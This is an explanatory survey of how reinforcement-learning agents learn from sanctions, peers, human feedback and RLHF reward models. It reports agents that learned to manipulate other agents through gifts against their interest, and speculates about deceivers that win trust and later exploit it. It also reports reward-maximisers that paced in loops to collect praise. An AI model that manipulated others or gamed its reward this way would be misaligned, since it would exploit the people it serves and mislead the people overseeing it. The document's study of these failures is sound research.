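Agents can coordinate through punishment with much less information about one another. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents share a public record of who punished whom and in what situation. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier network to predict, from a single image, whether the group would punish the agent in view. It then gets a bonus for zapping an agent when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and the target loses 10 points if it is zapped again soon afterwards, so agents also learn to avoid whatever the group punishes.

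In one test, sixteen agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the agents do best if they agree on one, but planting takes time away from eating. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and half from green. Averaged over 20 runs, the dominant colour came to make up more than half of all berries, and the agents earned more reward than ordinary A3C agents, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. The number of zaps did not fall, so the improvement must have come from a change in how the agents used them.

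Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The classifier learns whatever pattern the early punishments follow, and the bonus then reinforces that pattern. The method helps agents agree on a norm, but it has no mechanism for selecting a good one.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifier partway. When it kept learning in a variant of Cleanup, returns rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something forbidden, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets the rule. But a classifier that has stopped training can't adapt if the group's customs change.

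Even a pointless norm can be useful. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a game with one poisonous type of berry. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry the agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4, and the delay makes the cause hard to discover. The team trained some groups with no rule, some with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. The game marks any agent that breaks a taboo. When an agent punishes a marked agent, the punisher gains a net 15 points and the offender loses 35. An agent that punishes an unmarked agent loses 20.

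The poison taboo helped the agents on its own, but adding the pointless one made them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved outcomes in the middle stages of training. According to the researchers, an extra taboo gives agents more opportunities to practise punishment, a skill that carries over to the rule that matters. The idea of "silly rules" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which shows in a formal model that groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs, provided the rules themselves do not reduce payoffs. In Köster and colleagues' game, however, the environment supplied the rules and rewarded the punishers, so the experiment shows how agents may learn to enforce a norm but not how they would arrive at one.

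### What each method must know

| Method | What it requires | Difficulty with strangers or people |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion and social value orientation | Other agents' rewards during training | People can't broadcast a running score |
| Giving action | A way to add to another agent's reward | The recipient may not value the gift as the giver does |
| Incentive function, full version | The recipient's policy weights and learning rule | Outsiders seldom have access to either |
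| Incentive function with an estimated recipient | The recipient's observations, actions and rewards, and the fact that it learns by reinforcement | A person's rewards and learning rule are unknown |
| Learned sanctions | A shared record of punishments | The same act may be a punishment or something else |

Even when all the agents are machines, a company may refuse to reveal a reward function because it is proprietary or contains users' private data. Vinitsky and colleagues chose sanctions partly for this reason, and partly because people can use them too, as when a driver honks at a self-driving car. A honk can also be a warning, so the car would have to tell the two apart. The shared record helps, but agents that learned only from the sanctions they had observed themselves still beat the baseline, though by less.

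The version of the incentive function that estimates the recipient's policy also solved Escape Room, but more slowly. It still relied on the assumption that the recipient learns by policy gradient, which was true of the other agents in the experiment but may not be true of other recipients.

### Training another agent against its interest

An agent can learn to ignore false messages if following them does not increase its own reward. A reward from another agent is harder to resist because it becomes part of the recipient's own reward. *Deception in Social Learning* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in Harvest. An agent with unlimited rewards to give could reward the others for leaving much of the environment unexplored and keep most of the apples for itself. The others' total reward might even rise. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025)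 points out that gifts in this research are only numbers in a reward signal, not resources that the recipient needs for its task. An agent can therefore increase its score by accepting 2 points to give up an apple worth 1, even though it loses the apple.

Yang and colleagues' experiments produced some one-sided outcomes. When only one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could give the other extra reward as an incentive, the recipient learned to cooperate while the giver defected. Not counting the incentives, the giver got about 0 and the recipient about −3, which is worse than the −2 of mutual defection. The researchers also tried a version of Escape Room in which only the giver could use the door. The recipient would have received 0 for standing still, but its average reward was below zero even with the incentives included. Early incentives had trained it to pull the lever. By the time they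 no longer made up for the penalty for pulling it, the recipient was exploring too little to go back to standing still. The giver learned its behavior only by increasing its own reward, without anyone designing it to deceive.

Some possible defences against deception have improved cooperation in experiments, but those experiments didn't test them against a deceiver. In Lupu and Precup's version of Harvest, it helped to deduct the full value of a gift from the giver's own reward. This rule would at least make agents lose reward when they use gifts to manipulate others. Envious agents restrained overharvesters by fining them, but an agent using fines against deception would have to know whether another agent got ahead by deception or by skill. The review also cites work showing that cooperation depends on whether agents can choose their partners. It adds that, as of 2021, nobody had investigated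 agents that cooperate at first to win trust and exploit it later.

Other defences were only proposals when the review appeared. Repeated probing could test whether an agent takes opportunities to deceive, though the review describes such entrapment as highly unethical. Agents might also question one another through a communication channel that takes few resources to use, and look for signs of deception in the answers. In Yang and colleagues' work, recipients cannot refuse a payment. Both Yang and colleagues and the review suggest letting agents refuse, and the review proposes basing that decision on the giver's reputation.

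A recipient that could refuse would still need a way to recognise a bad offer. It might track its reward from the environment separately. In the one-sided Escape Room, this would have shown a loss every time the recipient pulled the lever. But the same test would reject the arrangement in Cleanup, where the cleaner ate almost no apples and depended on rewards from the other agent.

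## How can an agent learn by watching others who are not teaching it?

In the methods so far, a designer or another agent changes the learner's reward. An agent could also learn from others that give it nothing and have no interest in its progress, as a newcomer to a city finds the station by following people with suitcases. *Learning Social Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary reinforcement learning usually does not discover this unaided, even though following a skilled neighbour often leads to reward. (The work appeared at a conference in 2021 as *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.) The experiments placed novices in grid worlds alongside experts that pursued their own rewards. The novices used *model-free* algorithms, which learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what the environment will do next, and they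 did no better beside experts than alone.

### Why a demonstration leaves no trace

Suppose the only reward lies behind a locked door. To get it, an agent must pick up a key, open the door and walk to a goal, and it will almost never do all this by moving at random. A novice that watches an expert do it sees that the door can open, but gets no reward in that episode because it hasn't reached the goal itself.

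Each term of the policy gradient contains the return Gₜ, so an episode without any reward gives

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ = 0

Subtracting the average return b makes no difference if earlier episodes also earned no reward, because b is then zero. The policy doesn't change, which is the same result as if the expert had done nothing.

Q-learning avoids the problem only briefly. A new network gives every action a small random value, and training makes each state's value agree with the next one's, so an observed event has some effect on the network's weights. Without reward, however, all the values shrink towards zero. The target for the state with the open door is then 0 + γ × 0 = 0, and a network that outputs zero everywhere meets this target without representing the door.

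### A gradient without a reward

Ndousse and colleagues gave the novice a second task, which was to predict what it would see next. Extra layers take the policy network's internal encoding of the current image sₜ, together with the action aₜ, and produce a guess ŝₜ₊₁ at the next image. Training reduces the average error over an episode of T steps:

(1/T) × Σ | sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁ |

If the novice predicts a closed door and the expert opens it, the prediction is wrong regardless of the novice's reward. The gradient of that error passes back through the extra layers into the encoding that the policy also uses. Because the expert is part of the picture, the network must learn something about where the expert will go to predict the picture well, and it does so without access to the expert's observations or actions.

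This *auxiliary prediction loss* does not reward the novice for following anyone. The policy still learns only from reward, but it now uses an encoding that represents the expert's movements. When the novice happens to earn reward by going where the expert went, the policy gradient can reinforce following the expert.

### Goal Cycle

The team tested the idea in *Goal Cycle*, an environment where exploring alone brings heavy penalties. Three goal tiles lie among obstacles on a 13 by 13 grid, and an agent must keep visiting them in a fixed cyclic order that it cannot see. The layout changes every episode. An agent earns 1 for whichever goal it enters first and 1 for each later goal in the right order, but loses 1.5 for a wrong goal. Each agent's colour serves as a *prestige cue*, a visible sign of success. It shifts from red towards blue as the agent collects rewards and goes back to red when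 the agent makes a mistake.

After the first goal, an agent that guesses has two goals to choose from, and one is right. The guess is worth

½ × 1 + ½ × (−1.5) = −0.25

on average. With four goals, only one of the three remaining choices is right, and the guess is worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1.5), or about −0.67.

Three goals allow only two cycles, so a single guess also reveals which is correct, and the agent can then earn a reward of 1 for every later goal. An agent that has not yet learned to use this information loses reward on average when it guesses, so it learns to stop guessing. To produce experts, the team had to start training with a small penalty and raise it gradually.

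Each condition had five random seeds. All the agents that trained alone ended up stopping after one goal, for a return of 1, even though they also had the prediction loss. So did all the agents that trained beside experts without an extra loss. Only agents with both experts and an extra loss got further, so the prediction loss alone does not explain the improvement.

The zero-gradient argument does not strictly apply here, because the first goal always gives a reward. But once a novice reliably collects that 1 point and stops, its return is about average in every episode, so Gₜ − b is close to zero and the expert's progress round the cycle still has almost no effect on the policy.

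With an extra loss, the novices reached the experts' level in some seeds and learned nothing in others. Because the results were bimodal, the team chose not to calculate confidence intervals. Most of the successful novices then beat the experts. They waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties for its mistakes, and followed once the correct order of the goals was clear.

The paper is inconsistent about which loss enabled novices to outperform the experts. As a control, the team trained some novices to reconstruct the *current* image instead of predicting the next one. According to the main text, most seeds with the prediction loss outperformed the experts, but the caption to the learning curves says that four out of five seeds with the reconstruction loss did. An appendix caption also puts the reconstruction label on a graph of next-image prediction error, so the most likely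 explanation is a labelling error. The main text reports that reconstruction also helped, but less. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any training that makes the network represent the expert, even if the network doesn't have to predict the expert's next move.

### New places, absent experts and missing colours

The researchers then stopped training the agents and tested them in three unfamiliar environments, each with its own experts: a version of Goal Cycle with four goals, a larger grid divided into four rooms, and a maze. The original three-goal experts, whose learned routine no longer fitted, collected large penalties with four goals and did badly in the maze. The novices that had learned to watch others outscored those experts in both. These novices also easily outscored the agents that had trained alone, presumably because they had learned to follow whichever agents were succeeding,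 and this worked with new experts too.

However, an agent that learns to follow experts can lose other skills. In one run, the novice first learned to solve the three-goal task by exploring. After about 500,000 episodes, it had come to depend on the experts and stopped exploring when they were absent. The team then switched to a mixture in which 75 per cent of episodes were solo. The agent kept its ability to follow and became better on its own than agents that had only trained alone. The evidence that this works comes from a single seed.

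Without the penalty for wrong goals, agents did not come to rely on others. The novices still did better than the baselines when the maze also contained two agents that moved at random.

A mediocre expert is harder to discount than a random walker, though. Novices placed with imperfect experts still outperformed solo agents, but only one seed in five outperformed the experts. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI provides new insights into social learning* reports a 2022 talk in which Jaques, one of the researchers, warned that a self-driving car should not copy every car on the road, because not every driver is good. Agents in the experiments turn blue when they do well, but real drivers give no such signal. Ndousse and colleagues assume that success is visible and leave open how an agent could judge it otherwise.

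### When the other agent wants something else

All agents in Goal Cycle have the same goal. On a real road, the driver ahead may be skilled but have a different destination from the learner's, so following that driver could take the learner to the wrong place.

Standard *imitation learning* doesn't help here. It trains a network to reproduce the expert's action in each situation the expert met, so the network copies the expert's destination along with its driving. It also needs a record of what the expert saw and did. For comparison, Ndousse and colleagues trained an imitation learner on such records, and it scored below even the original three-goal experts in all three new environments. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, which at least separates the agent's goal from how it acts.

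Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, take this separation further. They treat a reward as the product of two parts:

R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w

Φ is a list of features that matter in the environment, such as touching a red coin or a green one, and all agents share it. The vector w contains one agent's *preferences*, meaning how much it gains or loses from each feature. An agent's *successor features*, Ψ(s, a), are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to meet if it takes action a and then carries on in its usual way. The value of that future to anybody is Ψ · w, with that person's or agent's own w. Nobody gives the learner Φ, Ψ or the other agents' preferences. It estimates them in stages:

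1. For each observed agent k, training adjusts Ψᵏ and wᵏ until Ψᵏ · wᵏ is high for the actions that k really took.
2. It then adjusts Φ and Ψᵏ until they agree, so that Φ(s, a) equals Ψᵏ(s, a) − γ Ψᵏ(s′, a′), the difference between the totals expected now and those expected one step later.
3. The learner fits its own w to the rewards it receives, using the same Φ.
4. When it has to act, it multiplies every agent's successor features, including its own, by its own w, and takes the action with the highest result.

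Suppose agent A's route, to the left, leads to 1 red coin and 4 green ones, and agent B's route, to the right, leads to 3 red and 1 green. A learner that gains 1 point for each red coin and loses 1 for each green one values A's route at −3 and B's at 2, so it goes right. If its preferences were reversed, it would go left. The learner can choose again at every step, so it doesn't have to adopt any one agent's goal.

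The researchers tested PsiPhi-Learning in a highway simulator under three conditions. When the other cars had the learner's goal, plain imitation was fastest and PsiPhi-Learning came close. When the other cars never moved, imitation did very badly, and PsiPhi-Learning performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the drivers differed in preferred speed, lane and following distance, which the researchers consider the most realistic case, PsiPhi-Learning clearly beat every alternative. Each result comes from three runs.

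The learner also adapted quickly to new goals. In a grid of coloured coins, the team gave it a goal it had never pursued, such as collecting red coins and avoiding green ones. It scored 0.2 out of 1 before any practice and 1.0 after one episode, because it only had to find a new w. An imitation method scored 0 at both points but reached 1.0 within 100 episodes.

PsiPhi-Learning needs more data than the novices in Goal Cycle had, because it requires a record of each action and which agent took it. It also assumes that the other agents are pursuing some goal fairly competently. Filos and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the best possible policy in a new task. That limit loosens as the learner's preferences diverge from those of the most similar agent it has observed, so watching agents with very different preferences guarantees little. The method does not cover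 situations in which agents must reason about one another's plans.

### Remembering after the expert has left

The novices in Goal Cycle could follow an expert, but they didn't have to remember the route. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) aimed to train agents that could see a demonstration once and repeat it alone, which they call *cultural transmission*. Their environment, GoalCycle3D, is a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. Agents have to visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, in either direction, and receive a reward of 1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each incorrect one.

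They measure transmission by comparing the agent's scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half only (A_half) and absent (A_solo), all relative to the expert's own score E:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores E, E/2 and 0 in the three conditions, so its CT is 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly has a CT of 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of 0, and so does one that has become good enough not to need the expert. In a simple world with four spheres, an agent passed through all of these stages during training. Its CT rose to 0.75, then approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising, because it had learned to test possible orders for itself, which an agent trained without an expert never learned to do.

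The recipe had five ingredients besides the learning algorithm:

- *Memory:* a recurrent network that carries information from one moment to the next.
- *An expert:* a scripted bot that knows the right order.
- *Expert dropout:* the bot disappears and reappears at random during training, so the agent gains by remembering what it saw.
- *An attention loss:* the network must predict where the other player is relative to itself. This serves the same purpose as Ndousse and colleagues' prediction loss, but the training program has to supply the true position.
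- *Automatic domain randomisation:* the program makes the worlds harder when CT is high and easier when it is low.

Across ten seeds, agents trained without any one of memory, the expert or the attention loss scored zero. Agents trained without dropout learned to follow the expert but scored lower on cultural transmission. In complex worlds, agents trained without the adaptive curriculum did significantly worse.

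To test recall, the researchers let the expert demonstrate for 900 steps and then removed it for nine more periods of the same length. The full agent kept scoring well for several periods, although its training episodes had lasted only two. An agent trained without dropout failed as soon as the expert left. The full agent could also learn from human demonstrations, but these were all recordings of one team member, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

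Another experiment used a method from research on animals. Each task has two correct solutions, the cycle and its reverse, and the expert showed one or the other. In 1,000 trials, every full cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. This is strong evidence that the agent got the information from the expert. It doesn't show whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path across the ground. The researchers could have checked this by moving the spheres when the expert left.

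The agent copies just as faithfully when the expert is wrong. If the bot demonstrated an incorrect order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the bot had gone, even though it lost a point for each wrong sphere. People in Najar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, largely stopped imitating a demonstrator who chose badly. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the agent's failure as a safety problem and attribute it to training only with near-perfect experts, which gave the agent no occasion to learn to doubt them. They suggest training with a mixture of experts, including unreliable ones and ones with other goals.

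### Who does the exploring?

The novices in Goal Cycle beat the experts by letting them make the heavily penalized mistakes. This works because the experts explore whether or not anyone is watching. If every agent were such a novice, they would all wait for another agent to explore first.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers formalised a similar problem in 1988. In his model, the best behaviour changes from time to time. Individual learners spend time and effort finding out what currently works, while social learners avoid that effort by copying someone else. When copiers are rare, they mostly copy individual learners and do better than them, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy one another, and more of what they learn is out of date. Copying stops spreading when both types do equally well. Because the number of copiers doesn't affect how well individual learners do, the population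 as a whole then does only as well as it would have if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies this result, known as Rogers' paradox, to language models trained on the output of other models.

Under favourable conditions, model-free reinforcement learning can discover copying without an auxiliary loss. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023), 100 agents searched for good solutions to an artificial problem, each with access to the solutions and payoffs of three others. The learner first copied the most common solution, then the best one. Later it began to copy only when a neighbour was doing better than itself, and to search at random otherwise. Its average payoff was 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of twelve standard strategies.

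This is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, because every step gave some reward and the agent received the others' solutions and payoffs directly as inputs. It didn't have to infer what an expert knew by watching it move. The design also helped the agents shift from copying to searching. All 100 agents ran the same policy, so they all began exploring together, and each gained from the others' discoveries. An agent with its own policy might have gotten more reward by continuing to copy.

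Language-model agents face the same choice, but they can also read one another's work. Some designs build this sharing into training. In *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents that can process both images and text train on their peers' successful runs, but they share one reward, so no agent loses by exploring for the group. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) builds on Ndousse and colleagues' work but gives the model a teacher.

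Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, removed these supports. Ten agents, each rewarded only for its own results, chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at what one peer had just chosen and earned before making its own choice, and its reasoning and choice shared a budget of 4,096 tokens. The information from peers was useful, since a simple hand-written rule for deciding whom to learn from earned about 26 points more over the 100 rounds with peers than without them.

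Given the same number of tokens, none of three language models did significantly better with peers to watch than without. Reward per token was 30 to 52 per cent lower with peers, although the drop was statistically significant only for the worst affected model, GPT-OSS-20B. When a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied an option, that option was better than any the agent had found itself in 93 per cent of comparable cases. But once a good option was visible, the agents all chose it and stopped trying others. Another model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes used up its tokens deliberating before it could act, and completed a choice in 81 per cent of rounds with peers, compared with 98 per cent without. Neither reserving half the tokens for acting nor forcing agents to search alone in 15 per cent of rounds closed the gap.

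The models' weights were fixed, so these results cannot be due to a missing gradient. The agents could see and use what their peers had found, but they were poor at deciding how much to keep exploring on their own.

In a second experiment, agents wrote and revised *skill files*, written procedures that a model reads before attempting a task, and could copy files from one another. Access to peers helped one model find useful skills sooner and reduced the number of tokens another used for learning by a third. Neither model clearly outperformed independent learners that had used the same number of tokens for learning. The agents improved the skills they copied and passed them on, but by the end, most of their skills descended from only one or two of the population's first revisions.

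## How can a person train an agent by judging what it does?

An agent can learn by watching others only if one of them can already do the task. Few people could steer a robot with a dozen joints, but most could watch it move and tell whether it was doing well. Their approval or disapproval can train the agent. However, it is hard to decide how the agent should interpret this feedback, because an agent that treats it as a reward to maximize learns something different from one that treats it as advice.

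### Predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. At each step:

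1. The program adds up the key presses since the last step to get a number, h.
2. If h is not zero, it adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). Silence changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The agent ignores the game's score and does not try to add up future approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which early actions led to a later reward, but an attentive trainer has already done this. For example, someone who approves of a move in the puzzle game Tetris has considered how it affects the rest of the board.

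In fast tasks, the agent has already taken more actions by the time the trainer reacts. One of the test tasks was Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. The program assumed that each key press referred to the agent's behaviour 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit among the steps in that window. A step entirely inside the window received 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, of the credit.

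Nine people trained Tetris agents by giving them feedback, and the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Three of the four methods they were compared with had cleared almost none by then, but the best of those three reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Human judgement helped the agents learn quickly at first but limited how well they eventually played. Agents aren't necessarily limited to their trainer's skill, though. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people trained agents to play a bowling game, and after 15 minutes every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

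### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER works best if an action in a given state always earns the same feedback. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence that feedback does depend on what the learner has been doing.

In one experiment, people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each person learned beforehand that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had been bad gave its first step an average of 9.8, while those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. On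 average, people praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and scolded the dog otherwise.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves like this, the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V is the expected return from following that policy throughout. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the dog nearly always takes the worst route, V is about 1 and the middle route has an advantage of about +1. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, V is about 3 and the middle route's advantage is about −1. The best route's advantage falls from about 2 towards 0, which could explain why trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Cobot's falling rewards may have had a similar cause.

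MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's feedback f directly into the policy gradient. It changes the policy's weights in proportion to

f × ∇ log π(a | s)

so f replaces the return minus its average, Gₜ − b. The program doesn't have to estimate any returns, because the person has supplied the comparison with the agent's usual behaviour.

The researchers argued that this converges to a local optimum if f equals the advantage. People can only approximate the advantage, since they must infer the policy from what the agent does. The guarantee may also be too strong, because Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback. They proved convergence for a modified version.

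On a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier training. One test showed why TAMER forgets what it has learned. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, and later rewarded it only once for the same thing. TAMER lowered its prediction of reward because the new total was smaller, so the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison does not show how well either method works for ordinary users.

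### Praise as a score

Neither method has the agent plan ahead to collect more praise. Other systems, including Cobot, treat feedback as a reward to maximise over time. Knox and Stone describe another such system, an agent by Thomaz and Breazeal in a virtual kitchen, which maximised the discounted sum of a person's feedback and the task's own reward.

Consider a trainer who wants a dog to walk to a house. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the discount factor is 0.9. From two steps away, going straight in earns

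1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

and the lesson ends. Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the first pair of steps. Each later pair is worth 0.81 times the one before, so the total is

0.55 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9

A pure reward-maximiser therefore never arrives. TAMER would predict +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so it would go forward until it arrived. COACH would make forward steps more likely and backward steps less likely, so it would arrive too. The trainer could also fix the problem by raising the penalty for a step back above 0.71, or by rewarding only the arrival.

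In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated whether people avoid such loops, or *positive reward cycles*. The dog in their study had to follow a four-step path round a garden and into a house. Of the 39 people who judged each possible move separately, 36 gave feedback that rewarded at least one loop. Some marked each move as right or wrong. Others rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house.

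In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs controlled by algorithms that learned from their feedback. Some algorithms maximised feedback, while others treated it as evidence of what the teacher wanted. People taught both types to stay on the path, but only the second type learned to finish the task reliably. The reward-maximisers walked up and down collecting praise, and the trainers did not respond by praising them less. Learners that could plan ahead did worse than those that learned by habit, presumably because they were better at finding ways to collect praise repeatedly. Reward-maximisers could still learn the task from a simulated teacher that saved its praise for arrival and punished mistakes, which could train every type of learner.

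People reduce their praise if training goes on long enough. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven simulated days, the longest loop yielded almost no reward on average, although people still praised the individual steps. The problem is therefore likely to be worst while the agent is still learning.

People also seem to interpret feedback as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if both convey the same message (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, 2021).

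### Comparing two attempts

A person can instead choose the better of two complete attempts. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, and RLHF does the same with pairs of answers from a language model. Comparisons avoid the loop if the clips are long enough. Anyone shown one dog entering the house and another pacing outside would choose the first, so a reward function that fits the choice must give the first dog the higher total. The learner's history probably affects the judgement less too, because the judge compares the two attempts with each other.

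To turn choices into a reward, engineers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r is the reward model's score, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0.

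Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of

loss = −log P(chosen ≻ rejected)

over all the recorded comparisons. If the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 88 per cent, the loss is 0.13. If it gave that answer only 12 per cent, the loss is 2.13, and the scores move much further.

The last stage trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL[π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x)]

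where x is the user's prompt, y is the answer and E is the average over prompts and answers. The second term is the KL penalty that kept the early chatbots to plausible English, with β as its weight. The policy with the highest value has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 0.5 higher than the other. With β = 0.25, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other.

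Each stage makes its own assumptions. Collecting comparisons assumes that the judge can tell which answer is better, so an error that a hurried judge misses counts as correct. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices reflect a single scale of value, with mistakes becoming rarer the further apart two answers are on that scale. Fitting a single reward model assumes that all the judges and the eventual users share that scale. Training the policy assumes that the reward model's scores remain accurate for new answers, even those unlike any that people have compared.

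### When the judges disagree

The assumption of a shared scale fails in an obvious way when people want different things. Imagine a chatbot that explains tax rules to equal numbers of experts and beginners. It can give a one-line answer, a full tutorial or something in between. On a scale where 0 is the value of no answer at all, the answers are worth:

| Answer | To experts | To beginners |
|---|---|---|
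| One line | 1 | −5 |
| Medium length | −1 | −1 |
| Full tutorial | −5 | 1 |

The medium answer wastes the experts' time and leaves the beginners confused, so both groups would rather have no answer. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Experts prefer the medium answer to the one-line answer only 12 per cent of the time, but beginners prefer it 98 per cent of the time, which averages to 55 per cent. The medium answer beats the tutorial by the same margin, while the one-line answer and the tutorial each win half the time against each other. A single reward model fits all three results by scoring the medium answer 0.2 above the other two.

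That small lead is enough to make the trained policy give the medium answer about 97 per cent of the time, if the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 0.05. If three-quarters of the judges were experts, the one-line answer would have the lead instead, and the beginners would get the answer worth −5 to them.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) produced this failure in a simulated maze where users wanted the agent to go to different places. A shared reward model averaged their preferences, and the agent trained on it went to a place that suited none of them.

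### A reward model for each user

Poddar and colleagues' remedy is to give the reward model a second input, z, a list of numbers that represents what a particular user wants. Nobody labels the users. An *encoder* network reads a few of one person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution q over z, and the reward model then scores each answer as r(s, z), where s is the prompt together with the answer. Training maximises

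E[log P(A ≻ B | z)] − KL[q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z)]

The first term rewards the two networks for predicting that person's choices. The second keeps the encoder's distributions close to a fixed distribution, p(z). The policy also takes z as an input and trains on values drawn from p(z), so it learns to serve many possible users. The encoder can then estimate a new person's z from their answers to a few questions, and the policy adapts to them without further training.

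Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the reward model may score states in the hundreds for one user and in tenths for another, which makes it hard to train one policy for both. The researchers replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also used the uncertainty in z to choose the most informative questions. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many.

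For language models, the team measured how often each reward model predicted a user's choice correctly. In the first test below, two users disagree about how to rank pets. In the others, each type of user judges answers by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Test | Shared reward model | Personalised reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 100% |
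| Two types of user (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four types of user (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Two types of user (Llama 2, 7B) | 47.2% | 76.4% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The gain is large with two types of user and much smaller with four. All the users were simulated. The team also removed comparisons on which everyone agreed, so the shared model had little chance to do well. The figures measure how accurately the models predict preferences, not the quality of a chatbot's answers.

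### Rewarding curiosity about the user

The personalised reward model can adapt only after its questions have been answered. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, instead train a language model to learn about the user during the conversation. Ordinary RLHF does little to encourage this, because the reward for a well-tailored answer comes only at the end of the conversation, and a model can score well on average by suiting the majority of users.

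Their method keeps a *belief*, b, which gives each possible type of user u a probability. After each reply, the belief changes according to Bayes' rule:

new b(u) ∝ P(reply | conversation, u) × old b(u)

Suppose that a student is equally likely to prefer stories or hands-on practice, and the model asks whether the student would like to try an exercise. If 90 per cent of hands-on learners would say yes and 10 per cent of the others would, a yes raises the probability of "hands-on" from 0.5 to 0.9. The model then receives an intrinsic reward for the improvement,

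γ φ(new b) − φ(old b)

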